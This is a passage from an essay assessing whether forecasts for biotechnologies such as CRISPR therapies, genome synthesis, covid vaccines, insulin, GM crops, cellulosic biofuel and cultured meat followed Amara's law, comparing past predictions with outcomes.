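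The FDA accepted Intellia's application on 8 September 2026 and is due to decide by 10 March 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside Is Almost Here* (2026). If the agency approves the drug, the first CRISPR medicine to work inside the body will arrive nearly 15 years after the 2012 paper.

Intellia's other leading programme shows why regulators may be careful. Nex-z uses the same approach to switch off a different liver gene in people with transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a faulty protein builds up in the heart and nerves. In October 2025 a patient in one of its phase 3 trials developed severe liver damage and died the following month. The FDA halted both late-stage trials, then allowed the smaller one to resume in January 2026 with closer monitoring of patients' livers. Hundreds of people had received nex-z by then, far more than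 have received lonvo-z, and a rare harm is easier to find in a larger group.

Companies are now trying in vivo editing on more common conditions. One infusion of CRISPR Therapeutics' CTX310 lowered triglycerides, a type of blood fat, by 63% in ten people with very high levels, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics CTX310 cuts triglycerides 63% in Phase 1b data* (2026). The company has also begun a trial for high blood pressure that doesn't respond to drugs. Showing that a treatment prevents heart attacks, rather than just improving a blood test, normally takes thousands of patients and several years. People with cheap pills that work will also accept less risk than people with a deadly inherited disease.

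#### One treatment for one baby

KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which left his liver unable to clear ammonia from his blood. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. His disorder affects the step just before the one that was faulty in Jesse Gelsinger. KJ's doctors worked at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania, where Gelsinger had died 25 years earlier.

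Within six months, the doctors and their partners designed a base editor for one of KJ's mutations, tested it in animals and got FDA permission to use it. He received the first dose in February 2025 and two more by April. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia, and he went home in June.

The speed is remarkable, but the medical result is less certain. His doctors didn't biopsy his liver because of the risk, so they don't know how many cells they corrected. With one patient and no comparison, they also can't say exactly how he would have done without the editor. The team reached the liver with nanoparticles that others had spent years developing, an advantage that a child with a brain or muscle disease would not have. The FDA has since proposed rules for bespoke treatments like his, which could make it easier to reuse the components for other children.

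### Crops and gene drives

DuPont's forecast of when CRISPR-edited food would reach dinner plates was only a year too early. In September 2021 the Japanese company Sanatech Seed began selling a CRISPR-edited tomato with several times the usual amount of GABA, a substance that may slightly lower blood pressure. In 2023 Pairwise introduced the first CRISPR-edited food in the United States, mustard greens edited to taste less bitter. As with medicines, older tools came first. Calyxt had been selling oil from soybeans edited with TALENs, another kind of engineered DNA-cutting protein, since 2019.

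These were real products, but they were far from changing what most people eat. Pairwise soon licensed its greens to Bayer and moved on to other work. Turning off a gene for bitterness is a fairly simple edit. Yield and drought tolerance are harder to change because they usually depend on many genes and on the weather.

Regulation has affected the progress of gene-edited crops at least as much as biology has. In 2018 the European Union's highest court decided that edited crops fell under the same strict law as older genetically modified ones, which discouraged companies from developing them for Europe. The United States and Japan were more permissive. England opened a simpler route to market in November 2025, and European Union negotiators agreed the next month to relax the rules for many edited plants. Because of these rules, a forecaster who judged the science correctly in 2015 could still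 have been wrong about Europe by a decade.

Gene drives have moved more slowly still. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the organisms that carry it. In 2018 Crisanti's team at Imperial College London used one to make female malaria mosquitoes sterile, and caged populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

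Crisanti's forecast that field tests were at least five to ten years away has held up so far, but he gave only a minimum, so a test in 2060 would also be consistent with it. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than genetics. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, the research group that Crisanti's work was part of, to stop its work in the country. The group had been releasing modified mosquitoes there that did not carry a gene drive. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, so a successful gene drive could have a larger effect on health than every gene-editing medicine now in trials.

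### The verdict on the four measures

Technical capability has advanced faster than many people expected in 2013. Base and prime editing did not exist then, and a hospital can now design an editor for a single child in months. Early forecasts seem most likely to have underestimated progress on this measure, but few were specific enough to confirm it. Delivery is the exception, because editors reach the liver and blood cells well but most other organs poorly, the same problem that held back gene therapy.

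For the first approved product, companies were too optimistic about their own trials, while Doudna's forecast for the field was slightly cautious. This is clearer evidence for the planning fallacy than for Amara's law. Whether in vivo editing follows the pattern depends on the FDA's decision in March.

Adoption was very slow at first and is now rising faster than at least one analyst predicted, but it is still far too low to show where it will level off.

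The effect on public health is too small to detect. About three-quarters of babies with sickle cell disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, but the 39 countries where Casgevy is approved are all in North America, Europe and the Middle East. Even if the drug were free, few African hospitals could offer the stem cell collection and chemotherapy that the treatment requires. CRISPR Therapeutics and others are working on ways to edit blood stem cells inside the body, which might make treatment there practical. In 2019, the National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation set a goal of having such treatments in trials by 2029, and widespread use would take much longer.

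Forecasts that editing will prevent heart attacks, eliminate malaria or transform harvests can't be judged yet either. Even a forecast made on the day the 2012 paper came out won't reach Ridley's fifteen-year mark until June 2027, or the twenty-five-year mark until 2037.

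## Is genome synthesis following the pattern?

A well-known forecast for genome synthesis reached its deadline in 2026. In June 2016, a group of 25 researchers proposed Genome Project-write, which aimed to cut the cost of engineering and testing large genomes more than 1,000-fold within ten years. Since then, the list price of synthetic genes has fallen less than tenfold, and nobody has built a genome in the size range the group had in mind. The field's one- and two-year forecasts have also been inaccurate.

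### From short strands to a working genome

Machines make DNA by adding one letter at a time to a growing strand. Each addition works about 99.5% of the time, according to EBRC's *Engineering Biology*, a research roadmap. The failures accumulate, so only about 35% of strands are complete at 200 letters, and fewer than 1% would be at 1,000. *DNA storage*, a 2025 review, puts the practical limit at around 300 letters.

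To make anything longer, researchers join short strands into longer pieces, then join those pieces, and repeat. The team that built a bacterial genome in 2010 joined 1,078 pieces of about 1,000 base pairs into 11 segments of about 100,000, then joined those into a whole genome, as Archer, Walker and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Yeast, Sixteen Synthetic Chromosomes, Infinite Possibilities*. A base pair is one letter of DNA and its partner on the opposite strand. Baker's yeast did much of the joining. Its cells repair their own DNA by matching similar sequences, and they join overlapping pieces from other organisms in the same way.

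Errors enter when a machine makes the DNA strands, when researchers join them and when they copy the result, according to *Engineered eMutS based magnetic separation system for high-fidelity DNA synthesis*. Twist Bioscience, a leading supplier, gives an error rate of one letter in 7,500 for its cheapest long pieces in its price list, *Gene Synthesis*. A human genome made from them would contain about 400,000 mistakes. The company charges more for copies it has checked. A single mistake can be fatal to a cell. In 2010, one missing letter in an essential gene delayed a genome synthesis team for weeks.

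A genome with no errors can still fail because its designers misunderstood something. Researchers also have to get it into a cell, and long DNA molecules break easily. Sudarshan Pinglay, a geneticist at the University of Washington, wrote in June 2026 that inserting synthetic DNA into cells was still a bottleneck.

### Progress since the first synthetic genomes

| Year | Genome | Base pairs | Result |
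|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | phiX174, a virus that infects bacteria | 5,386 | Infected bacteria as the natural virus does |
| 2008 | *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium | About 580,000 | Complete, but never shown to run a cell |
| 2010 | *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium | About 1,080,000 | Took over a cell of a related species |
| 2016 | Minimal version of the 2010 genome | About 530,000 | Runs a cell with 473 genes instead of 901 |
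| 2019 | *E. coli*, a bacterium, recoded | About 4 million | Runs a cell |
| 2025 | *E. coli*, recoded more heavily | About 4 million | Runs a cell, but it grows slowly |
| 2025 | Baker's yeast | About 11 million | All 16 chromosomes made, but not yet together in one cell |

Craig Venter's researchers built the first four. The minimal cell was an attempt to find out which genes life requires, but its makers did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. Ten years later, the simplest and best-studied microbes still need more than 70 genes that nobody understands, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026).

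Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge made both *E. coli* genomes. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and most of the 64 triplets, called codons, have synonyms. Chin's team replaced three codons with synonyms throughout the genome in 2019 and seven in 2025, which took more than 100,000 changes. Researchers can then give the unused codons new meanings, for instance to make proteins with building blocks that natural cells don't use. Viruses also reproduce poorly in such cells, because they rely on the standard code.

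The record length for a synthetic genome grew 200-fold between 2003 and 2010, doubling about every 11 months, but grew less than fourfold over the next nine years. At the earlier rate, a synthetic human genome would have been possible by about 2020.

#### The yeast that was almost finished in 2017

The synthetic yeast project, Sc2.0, is the best record of how genome synthesis progresses, because its leaders repeatedly announced finishing dates. It began in 2006 under Jef Boeke, now at New York University. Yeast cells, like human cells, keep their DNA in a nucleus, so synthesizing the yeast genome is a step towards synthesizing larger ones. Laboratories in several countries each replaced the natural DNA of one chromosome piece by piece, producing strains with one synthetic chromosome and 15 natural ones.

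By March 2017 the consortium had finished six of the 16 synthetic yeast chromosomes. It hoped to design and build the rest by the end of that year, according to NYU Langone's *Researchers Assemble Five New Synthetic Yeast Chromosomes* (2017). Cells running on the full synthetic set would follow in 2018, according to *Synthetic genome nearly complete, paving way for bespoke organisms*, a news article archived by News Sniffer. A later NYU Langone web page, *Designer Yeast*, gave the end of 2020 as the completion date for the chromosomes. The consortium announced the last one in January 2025 (Goold, 2025, *Synthesising success*). Work that was expected to take ten more months had taken almost eight years.

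Combining the synthetic chromosomes in one cell is also slow. Boeke's team crossed strains with different synthetic chromosomes and searched the offspring for cells that had inherited both. By November 2023 the team had a strain whose DNA was more than half synthetic, according to *Yeast with more than 50% synthetic genome is created in the lab* (2023). In May 2026 Archer and colleagues described the first fully synthetic cell of this kind as "within reach", eight years after it was originally due.

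The delay came from building and debugging the chromosomes, not from the price of DNA. MIT Technology Review's *Designer Chromosomes Point to New Synthetic Life-Forms* reported that Boeke's team was paying about 10 cents a letter in 2017, and the News Sniffer article put the cost of the whole genome at $1.25 million or more, which is little for a project with over 200 scientists. Each chromosome took at least a year to make, and then the researchers had to find out why the cells were unhealthy. On the last chromosome, they traced much of the trouble to short sequences they had inserted throughout the genome to let them shuffle it later. *Construction and iterative redesign of synXVI* explains that some of these sequences, placed next to stretches that probably weren't real genes, disturbed the real genes nearby.

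### The 1,000-fold goal

The wording of the 2016 goal varies between documents. In Boeke (2016), the version that *Science* put online in June, the goal is to reduce costs "by over 1000-fold within 10 years". In the version printed in July, Boeke, Church and colleagues (2016) changed this to "1/1000th of previous efforts". Both versions apply to genomes of 0.1 billion to 100 billion base pairs in cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes). Cost reduction is also the primary goal in GP-write (2016), the project's white paper. The goal is more ambitious in HGP-write (2016), the report on the planning meeting, with the project's leaders overseeing the synthesis of human-sized genomes within ten years.

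Nobody has done that. The smallest genome covered by the goal would be about nine times as long as the synthetic yeast genome. Archer and colleagues list pieces of human DNA that have been built from synthetic fragments. One of the largest is 1.14 million base pairs long, about 1/2,600 of the human genome. Its makers put it into early mouse embryos.

The cost goal is harder to score, because nobody had synthesised a genome of even 0.1 billion base pairs by 2016, so there was no previous cost to divide by 1,000. But Boeke and colleagues said that synthesising a human genome at 2016 prices would cost more than the $3 billion Human Genome Project. A thousandth of that is about $3 million. In December 2026 Twist sells checked genes from 9 cents per base pair, so the DNA for one copy of the human genome would cost at least $270 million. That is 90 times the target, and it excludes the cost of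 joining the pieces and testing the result.

List prices for synthetic DNA have barely moved in ten years. *Beyond The $1K Genome* (Leproust, 2015) reported that established suppliers charged 20 to 60 cents per base pair in 2015. WIRED's *Cheap DNA Sequencing Is Here. Writing DNA Is Next* (2015) reported that Twist planned to start selling at 10 cents in 2016. Twist's standard price for short genes checked for errors was 9 cents by 2020, according to the prospectus reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, and is still 9 cents today. In January 2026 a competitor, Elegen, announced prices as low as 7 cents. Even the drop from the highest 2015 price to Elegen's lowest is less than ninefold.

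The goal covered engineering as well as synthesis, and editing has become much cheaper. In 2019 the laboratory of George Church, one of the project's founders, reported making more than 13,000 edits in a single human cell, all to copies of one repeated sequence that a single guide molecule can find. But the project's flagship, an "ultrasafe" cell line resistant to viruses, would have needed different changes at thousands of places.

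As a first-year graduate student, Pinglay attended a private meeting at Harvard about the project. Ten years later, in *Why a Synthetic Human Genome is Still Worth Building*, he concluded that the project "never really got off the ground". The technology wasn't ready, and the founders didn't raise enough money. They had hoped to start with $100 million in 2016.

The lack of money makes the failure harder to interpret. Boeke and colleagues called their goal "necessarily ambitious" and expected the project itself to push prices down, as the Human Genome Project had done for sequencing, so it is unfair to treat the goal as a simple prediction of prices. Still, anyone forecasting a technology has to consider that nobody may pay for it, and people who used the goal as a forecast were much too optimistic at ten years. Bill Gates counted ten years as the long run, so this example goes against his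 version of the law.

#### Two more price targets

Emily Leproust, then Twist's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that synthesizing DNA at 2 cents per base pair would be the equivalent of the $1,000 genome in sequencing. She expected to reach that price in much less than the decade sequencing had needed. She was wrong by list prices, but the physicist Rob Carlson, who has collected DNA prices since 2000, gives 3 cents for 2016 and 2 cents for 2017 in *DNA synthesis cost data* (2022). By his figures, the price would have reached her target within two years. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives 4 cents for 2023.

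Discounts for large orders probably explain the gap between these figures and the list prices. Carlson warns that suppliers have often sold DNA below cost, sometimes until they went bankrupt. Such prices are poor evidence that the technology has become cheap.

In 2019, scientists from Genome Project-write published a roadmap for writing a human genome for $1,000 within ten years, GEN reported. To meet that goal by 2029, the cost would have to fall about 270,000-fold from Twist's current prices.

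### Why writing DNA stayed expensive

Buying a human genome's worth of DNA as synthetic genes checked for errors would cost more than a million times as much as sequencing the genome, which costs about $200. The two technologies' progress was once closer. In Carlson's data, the price of synthetic genes fell about tenfold in six years, from $4 per base pair in 2003 to 39 cents in 2009, then took five more years to fall to 15 cents.

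Part of the reason is technical. A sequencing machine can read the same stretch of DNA 30 times, and a computer can then correct errors by taking the most common letter at each position. Synthesis has to produce a physical molecule with every letter right, so somebody has to find and discard the faulty molecules.

Manufacturers can now make thousands or millions of different short DNA strands at once on a silicon chip. Carlson (2025), in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, reports claims that these strands cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per letter, which is 90 to 9,000 times less than the price per letter of a checked gene. Most of the difference pays for assembling, purifying and checking the DNA, and *On-Chip DNA Assembly via Dielectrophoresis* explains that these steps have not shrunk onto chips in the same way. Forecasts for genes based only on the price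 of short strands would therefore have been far too hopeful, and gene prices would also have led to overly hopeful forecasts for genomes.

Carlson also gives an economic explanation. A faster computer needs more transistors, so demand for better computers kept increasing demand for transistors. Synthetic DNA is different because cells copy it for free. A company may order many versions of a gene while developing a product, but once it has put the best version into a microbe, it never has to order that gene again. In sequencing, by contrast, each new patient has a new genome to sequence. *Minimum-Cost Synthetic Genome Planning*, published in July 2026, describes how to save money by copying as much of a new genome as possible from existing DNA.

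The resulting market was tiny. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Carlson estimated that suppliers shipped about a billion base pairs of synthetic genes worldwide in 2014. At that rate, the industry would have needed three years to supply the DNA for one human genome. Carlson wrote in 2022 that the industry's revenue had hardly grown in ten years, because prices fell about as fast as sales volume rose. He thinks the business will stay difficult until customers buy DNA in bulk, perhaps to store computer data.

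Prices also don't reflect some of the progress. Twist's longest standard gene had 5,000 base pairs in 2020 and has 7,000 now, and Ansa Biotechnologies, which uses enzymes to build DNA, sells pieces of up to 50,000. With longer pieces, customers have less joining to do. In January 2026, *Construction of complex and diverse DNA sequences using DNA three-way junctions* described a new way to join many fragments. Methods like these address the expensive part of the work, so prices may start to fall faster than they have since 2016.

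### The promises of 2010

When Venter announced the synthetic cell in May 2010, he talked about fuels and vaccines. His company was working with ExxonMobil on algae that would turn carbon dioxide into fuel, and he suggested that synthetic DNA might help make the following year's flu vaccine. After Venter died in April 2026, Nspirement published an essay in which a biochemist asked whether the field had delivered on its promise.

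The algae never produced fuel for sale, and ExxonMobil stopped funding the work by early 2023. Venter's vaccine method worked in tests, but manufacturers still grow most flu vaccine in eggs. His broader idea, that researchers could start making a vaccine from a sequence sent by computer, came true in 2020, when Moderna and BioNTech designed their coronavirus vaccines from a published sequence. They used synthetic DNA as the template for the vaccines' RNA. This was a huge success for short synthetic DNA, but it did not depend on synthetic genomes.

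Investors put most of their money into made-to-order microbes, with poor results:

- **Amyris** engineered yeast to make an ingredient of malaria drugs, then went public in 2010 with plans for fuel. It withdrew its production targets in 2012, moved into cosmetics and filed for bankruptcy in August 2023.
- **Zymergen** raised about $500 million on the stock market in April 2021. Less than four months later it admitted that its first product, a film for foldable screens, would earn nothing that year. Ginkgo bought what was left in 2022, and the business went bankrupt in 2023.
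- **Ginkgo Bioworks** designs microbes for other companies. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion, and by the end of 2024 its shares had lost more than 95% of their value.

DNA suppliers had also placed great hope in Ginkgo. According to a Twist Bioscience press release, Ginkgo was buying at least 100 million base pairs from Twist in 2016, about a tenth of the previous year's world market, and planned to triple its order. Demand on that scale could have paid for better technology, but it depended on Ginkgo's customers finding products that sold.

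Engineered microbes are useful despite the companies' failures. In early 2024 Antheia reported brewing thebaine, a starting material for the overdose drug Narcan, with engineered yeast in 116,000-litre batches. Each batch yields about a tonne, enough for roughly 100 million doses, according to the Stanford review. Insulin has come from engineered microbes since the 1980s. These microbes have a few added or altered genes in an otherwise natural genome. These changes are usually enough, which is one reason so few customers have wanted a whole synthetic genome.

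### Human chromosomes and AI-written viruses

In June 2025 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, announced £10 million for the Synthetic Human Genome project, led by Chin. The project aims to develop the tools for building a human chromosome. Its funding is about an eighth of the initial amount sought for Genome Project-write, the larger effort proposed in 2016.

The DNA for a synthetic human chromosome would be affordable. Chromosome 21, the smallest, has about 47 million base pairs, which would cost roughly $4 million at Twist's lowest price for checked genes. Handling the DNA is the hard part. *First phase of synthetic human genome project successfully completes* (Moran, December 2025) reported that the team could move natural human chromosomes into mouse stem cells, keep them stable there and replace parts of them with synthetic DNA. This lets the researchers work on a chromosome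 without killing the human cell that depends on it. They have not yet made a whole synthetic chromosome.

Pinglay wants a different goal from the one in 2016. He thinks an ultrasafe cell line would mostly apply what biologists already know about the genetic code, whereas reducing the human genome to a minimum would show them which parts a cell needs. Only about 2% of the genome codes for genes in the usual sense, so a minimal version could also be much shorter and cheaper to make.

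AI may help with the design. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first complete, working genomes written by AI. They used Evo, a model trained on natural DNA sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text, to write new versions of phiX174, the virus that Venter's team had synthesised in 2003. The virus infects only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, so the approach could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

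A success rate of about 5% is impressive for genomes that no organism had ever had, but phiX174 is around 200 times shorter than the bacterial genome synthesized in 2010. It was also quick to test, since researchers can see within hours whether a virus kills bacteria. The Stanford review identifies testing as a bottleneck, because nobody can reliably predict what a completely new sequence will do. A model that writes a million-letter genome in an afternoon saves little time if researchers then need years to find out why the cell is sick.

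People in 2010 seem not to have foreseen AI-written genomes. The 2016 white paper listed artificial intelligence among the tools that the project should improve, but it gave no date for a working AI-designed genome, so there is no forecast to evaluate.

### How to recognise an underestimate

If someone builds a human genome in 2040, the forecast for 2026 will still have been too high. Enthusiasts will probably say that Amara was right, but that will depend on whether forecasts for 2040 were too low.

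Few people have published such forecasts. Pinglay hopes that first-year graduate students will be able to do genome-scale engineering by 2036, an expectation high enough that it is unlikely to prove an underestimate. Without better forecasts, past trends can serve as a rough standard. The record length for a synthetic genome running a cell doubled about every five years between 2010 and 2019. At that rate, it will reach three billion base pairs, about the length of a human genome, in the 2060s. A synthetic human genome running a cell by 2045 would therefore be about two decades ahead of the trend. If prices follow the trend of the last six years, checked genes will cost 9 cents per base in 2036, so a price below 1 cent would be a clear surprise.

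Neither result would show that the technology had affected anyone's health. To test that, forecasters would have to predict how many patients will receive medicines made in, or consisting of, cells with synthetic genomes, and the actual number would have to exceed their prediction. Such medicines have no measurable effect on health today, and a forecast of zero such patients in 2036 would be defensible.

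Forecasts made now may also be too low simply because the field's reputation is at a low point in 2026, after the bankruptcies and the missed goal. Some forecasts for gene therapy were too low for the same reason. An analyst could check for this by asking the same people to forecast both 2028 and 2046. Amara's law implies that their forecasts for 2028 will be too high, while a slump in the field's reputation would make both too low.

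## Which biotechnologies did not follow the pattern?

A technology can depart from Amara's law in the short run, the long run, or both. Covid-19 vaccines arrived sooner than experts expected, so their short-run forecasts were too low. Genetically engineered insulin and crops reached large markets quickly, with little early disappointment. Forecasts for cellulosic biofuel and cultured meat have been too high at nearly every time horizon that has passed.

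### Covid-19 vaccines came early

Experts had good reason to expect a long wait for a covid vaccine. New vaccines took more than ten years on average, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five, according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) reported estimates of 12 to 18 months for a fast-tracked one. But in a 2020 survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23% of doctors thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

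The most careful record is *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, by Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020). Between 23 June and 5 July 2020 they surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, mostly Canadian academics, with a median of 25 years' experience. Each specialist gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three events in the United States or Canada. The table shows the typical answers, which the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* lists in full.

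| Event | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to people at highest risk | February 2021 | March–April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September–October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021, in the United States |

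Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, Canada on 9 December and the United States on 11 December. All three events in the table happened before the typical expert's soonest date. The experts had also given the first large trial a 40% chance of failing to show a benefit. In Pfizer's first results, the vaccine prevented more than 90% of cases.

Only 28 of the 72 experts invited took part, but laypeople were similarly pessimistic. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to about 2,000 ordinary Americans and Canadians. Their median guesses for when a vaccine would be available to the public were August and September 2021.

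Manufacturing forecasts were further off. McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, combined expert interviews with a mathematical model. They gave a 50% chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine by the end of April 2021, and thought that making enough for the world's 50 million medical staff would probably take more than a year after that. Two months after the British authorisation, people around the world had received about 100 million doses, enough to give 50 million people two each.

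US officials and Pfizer had the most reason to exaggerate, but their forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine were more accurate than those of independent experts. The officials had talked of early 2021, which one of Kane's co-authors counted among the "overly optimistic government projections". In May 2020 Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. The result came nine days after that.

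The experts had spent their careers watching vaccines develop slowly, but in 2020 several of the usual causes of delay were missing. Research on the related viruses SARS and MERS had already shown which viral protein to target. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Widespread infection also shortened the trials, since a trial can end once enough participants have fallen ill.

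However, forecasts of vaccine adoption in the first few weeks were too high, consistent with the first half of Amara's law. US officials promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but about three million had received a dose by then.

#### Restarting the clock in 1990

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA, or mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. In 1990 researchers at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA into the muscles of mice and found that the cells made the protein it encoded. An mRNA vaccine similarly makes a patient's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus.

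Turning mRNA into a medicine took thirty years. The body destroys mRNA quickly, and the immune system reacts to it as if to an infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks reduced that reaction. Other researchers developed the lipid nanoparticles that protect mRNA on its way into cells.

mRNA medicine fits only the second half of Amara's law, because people underestimated it in the long run but few expected too much of it at the start. Karikó struggled to win grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Counted from 1990, the field went three decades without a product and then delivered billions of doses. A sceptic in 1995 would have been right to predict no mRNA medicine by 2005, but badly wrong to predict none by 2025.

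How well the mRNA vaccines fit Amara's law therefore depends on the starting date. Forecasts made in 2020 were too low over a period of months, which contradicts the claim that people overestimate technology in the short run. The indifference to mRNA vaccines in the 1990s proved mistaken over 25 or 30 years, which supports the claim that people underestimate technology in the long run. With either starting date, there was no early overestimate of whether an mRNA vaccine would work.

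### Insulin and genetically modified crops

In 1978, most of the insulin that people with diabetes injected came from pigs and cattle. Genentech's *Cloning insulin* describes train cars full of frozen pancreases at Eli Lilly's insulin factory in Indiana. Making one pound of insulin required glands from 23,500 animals. In August of that year, researchers at Genentech, a young company in California, produced human insulin in *E. coli* bacteria. The FDA approved it in October 1982 for sale by Lilly as Humulin.

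Insulin is weaker evidence than the vaccines because there is no well-known forecast of its launch date to check. But anyone who predicted it would launch within five years would have been right. In the same year, David Baltimore predicted that gene therapy would also arrive within five years, but even its first approved trial was twelve years away.

Lilly had several advantages over the gene therapists. Doctors already knew what insulin did and how much to give, and the bacterial product was chemically identical to human insulin. Lilly and the FDA also worked together on the new risks, according to the agency's history of the drug. Lilly's bacteria needed such specific nutrients that they could not have survived outside the laboratory.

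Human insulin had a modest effect on health. It never proved more effective than animal insulin, though it caused fewer allergic reactions, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Lilly sold animal insulin in the United States until the mid-2000s, so human insulin took more than twenty years to replace it completely. A forecaster could have been right about the approval but far too hopeful about how much better patients would feel.

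#### Crops that spread fast in a few countries

Farmers adopted genetically modified crops faster than patients have adopted almost any new medicine. Monsanto's soybeans, which survive a common weedkiller, went on sale in the United States in 1996. Soybeans of this type covered 17% of the country's soybean area in 1997, 54% in 2000 and 87% in 2005.

Around the end of 2006, ISAAA, an organisation that promotes these crops, predicted that by 2015 about 20 million farmers in 40 countries would be growing them on 200 million hectares. ISAAA's own count for 2015 was up to 18 million farmers in 28 countries on about 180 million hectares. The forecast for area was 11% too high after nine years, which is very good for a biotechnology forecast, but the forecast for countries was over 40% too high.

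Genetically modified crops spread widely in the countries that accepted them and hardly at all in most others. The United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India have about nine-tenths of the world's area planted with these crops. Farmers in the European Union grow only one, a type of maize, almost entirely in Spain and Portugal. A forecaster in 1996 would have needed opposite forecasts for the United States and France, even when working from the same research.

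Crops meant to help consumers have done worse than crops that save farmers work. In July 2000, Time claimed on its cover that Golden Rice, which is modified to supply vitamin A, could save a million children a year. The Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. After 26 years, the crop has not yet met the early hopes for it.

### Cellulosic biofuel

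Most American fuel ethanol is made from maize starch, which enzymes turn into sugar and yeast then ferments. Stalks, grass and wood are cheaper and don't compete with food, but their sugars are bound up in cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. To make cellulosic ethanol, a factory first has to break down the cellulose with heat, chemicals or more powerful enzymes.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* lists the yearly targets Congress set for cellulosic fuel in 2007. The output figures below are in millions of gallons of ethanol or the equivalent, and come mainly from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*.

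| Year | Target set in 2007 | Output | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | None | 0% |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 140 | 4.7% |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 506 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 669 | 4.2% |

The 15-year target was 24 times too high, and the shortfall in gallons was larger for targets further in the future. Even these figures overstate the technology's success, because in 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to count biogas from landfills and waste digesters as cellulosic fuel, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Renewable natural gas used to meet 82 percent of federal targets*. Biogas now makes up most of the total, and the liquid fuel from grass and straw that Congress had in mind is a small part of the rest.

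A legal target is not quite a forecast, since Congress hoped the requirement would itself create the industry. Congress also let the EPA lower the target when there wasn't enough fuel, and the agency did so every year from the start, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. To decide how far to cut, the EPA produced a second, much shorter-range set of forecasts of how much fuel would be available.

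The agency's early predictions were poor. For 2012 it required 8.65 million gallons, and producers made about 20,000. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw that requirement out because the EPA had let its wish to promote the fuel colour its forecast. The later record is much better. The requirements for 2016 and 2017 turned out 21% and 23% too high, the one for 2018 was 9% too low, and the one for 2019 was within about 1%. (The final figures for 2020 and 2021 don't count as forecasts, because the agency settled them only in June 2022, according to the EPA's *Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022*.)

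This is the reverse of Amara's pattern. The one-year forecasts became roughly accurate after a court required the forecaster to be neutral, but the long-term target was unrealistic throughout.

Engineers got cellulosic ethanol plants to run, but not cheaply or reliably enough. The straw and stalks arrived dirty, wet and bulky, and they clogged the machinery. Oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015. DuPont opened a large plant in Iowa in autumn 2015 and shut it about two years later.

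### Cultured meat

Producers of cultured meat, also called cultivated or lab-grown meat, take cells from an animal and multiply them in steel bioreactors, in a liquid containing sugars, amino acids and other nutrients. Mark Post of Maastricht University presented the first cultured-meat burger in 2013. Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid most of its €250,000 cost, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026).

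In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions for the research group Rethink Priorities. Most came from companies and a handful of researchers. By 2021, the deadlines for 84 predictions had passed, and 75 of those predictions were wrong. Of the 65 about when cultured meat would be on the market, 56 were wrong, all of them too optimistic.

Some of the nine correct predictions were easy to get right. Eat Just, an American company, predicted in December 2020 that it would sell a chicken nugget in Singapore that same week, and it did. In December 2018 Aleph Farms, an Israeli company, said that its steak would not be on sale for at least two years, which counts as correct. It also said that month that it expected the steak to be ready to sell within two years, which counts as wrong. Singapore approved the steak in August 2026, and the company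 plans to launch it there in 2027, according to *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026).

Even the first sale was less significant than it seemed, because Eat Just sold the nuggets at a loss in a private members' club. According to comments under *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), the version of Dullaghan's count posted on a discussion forum, volunteers in Singapore later tried to order some but never got any. The club was offering ten takeaway portions a week.

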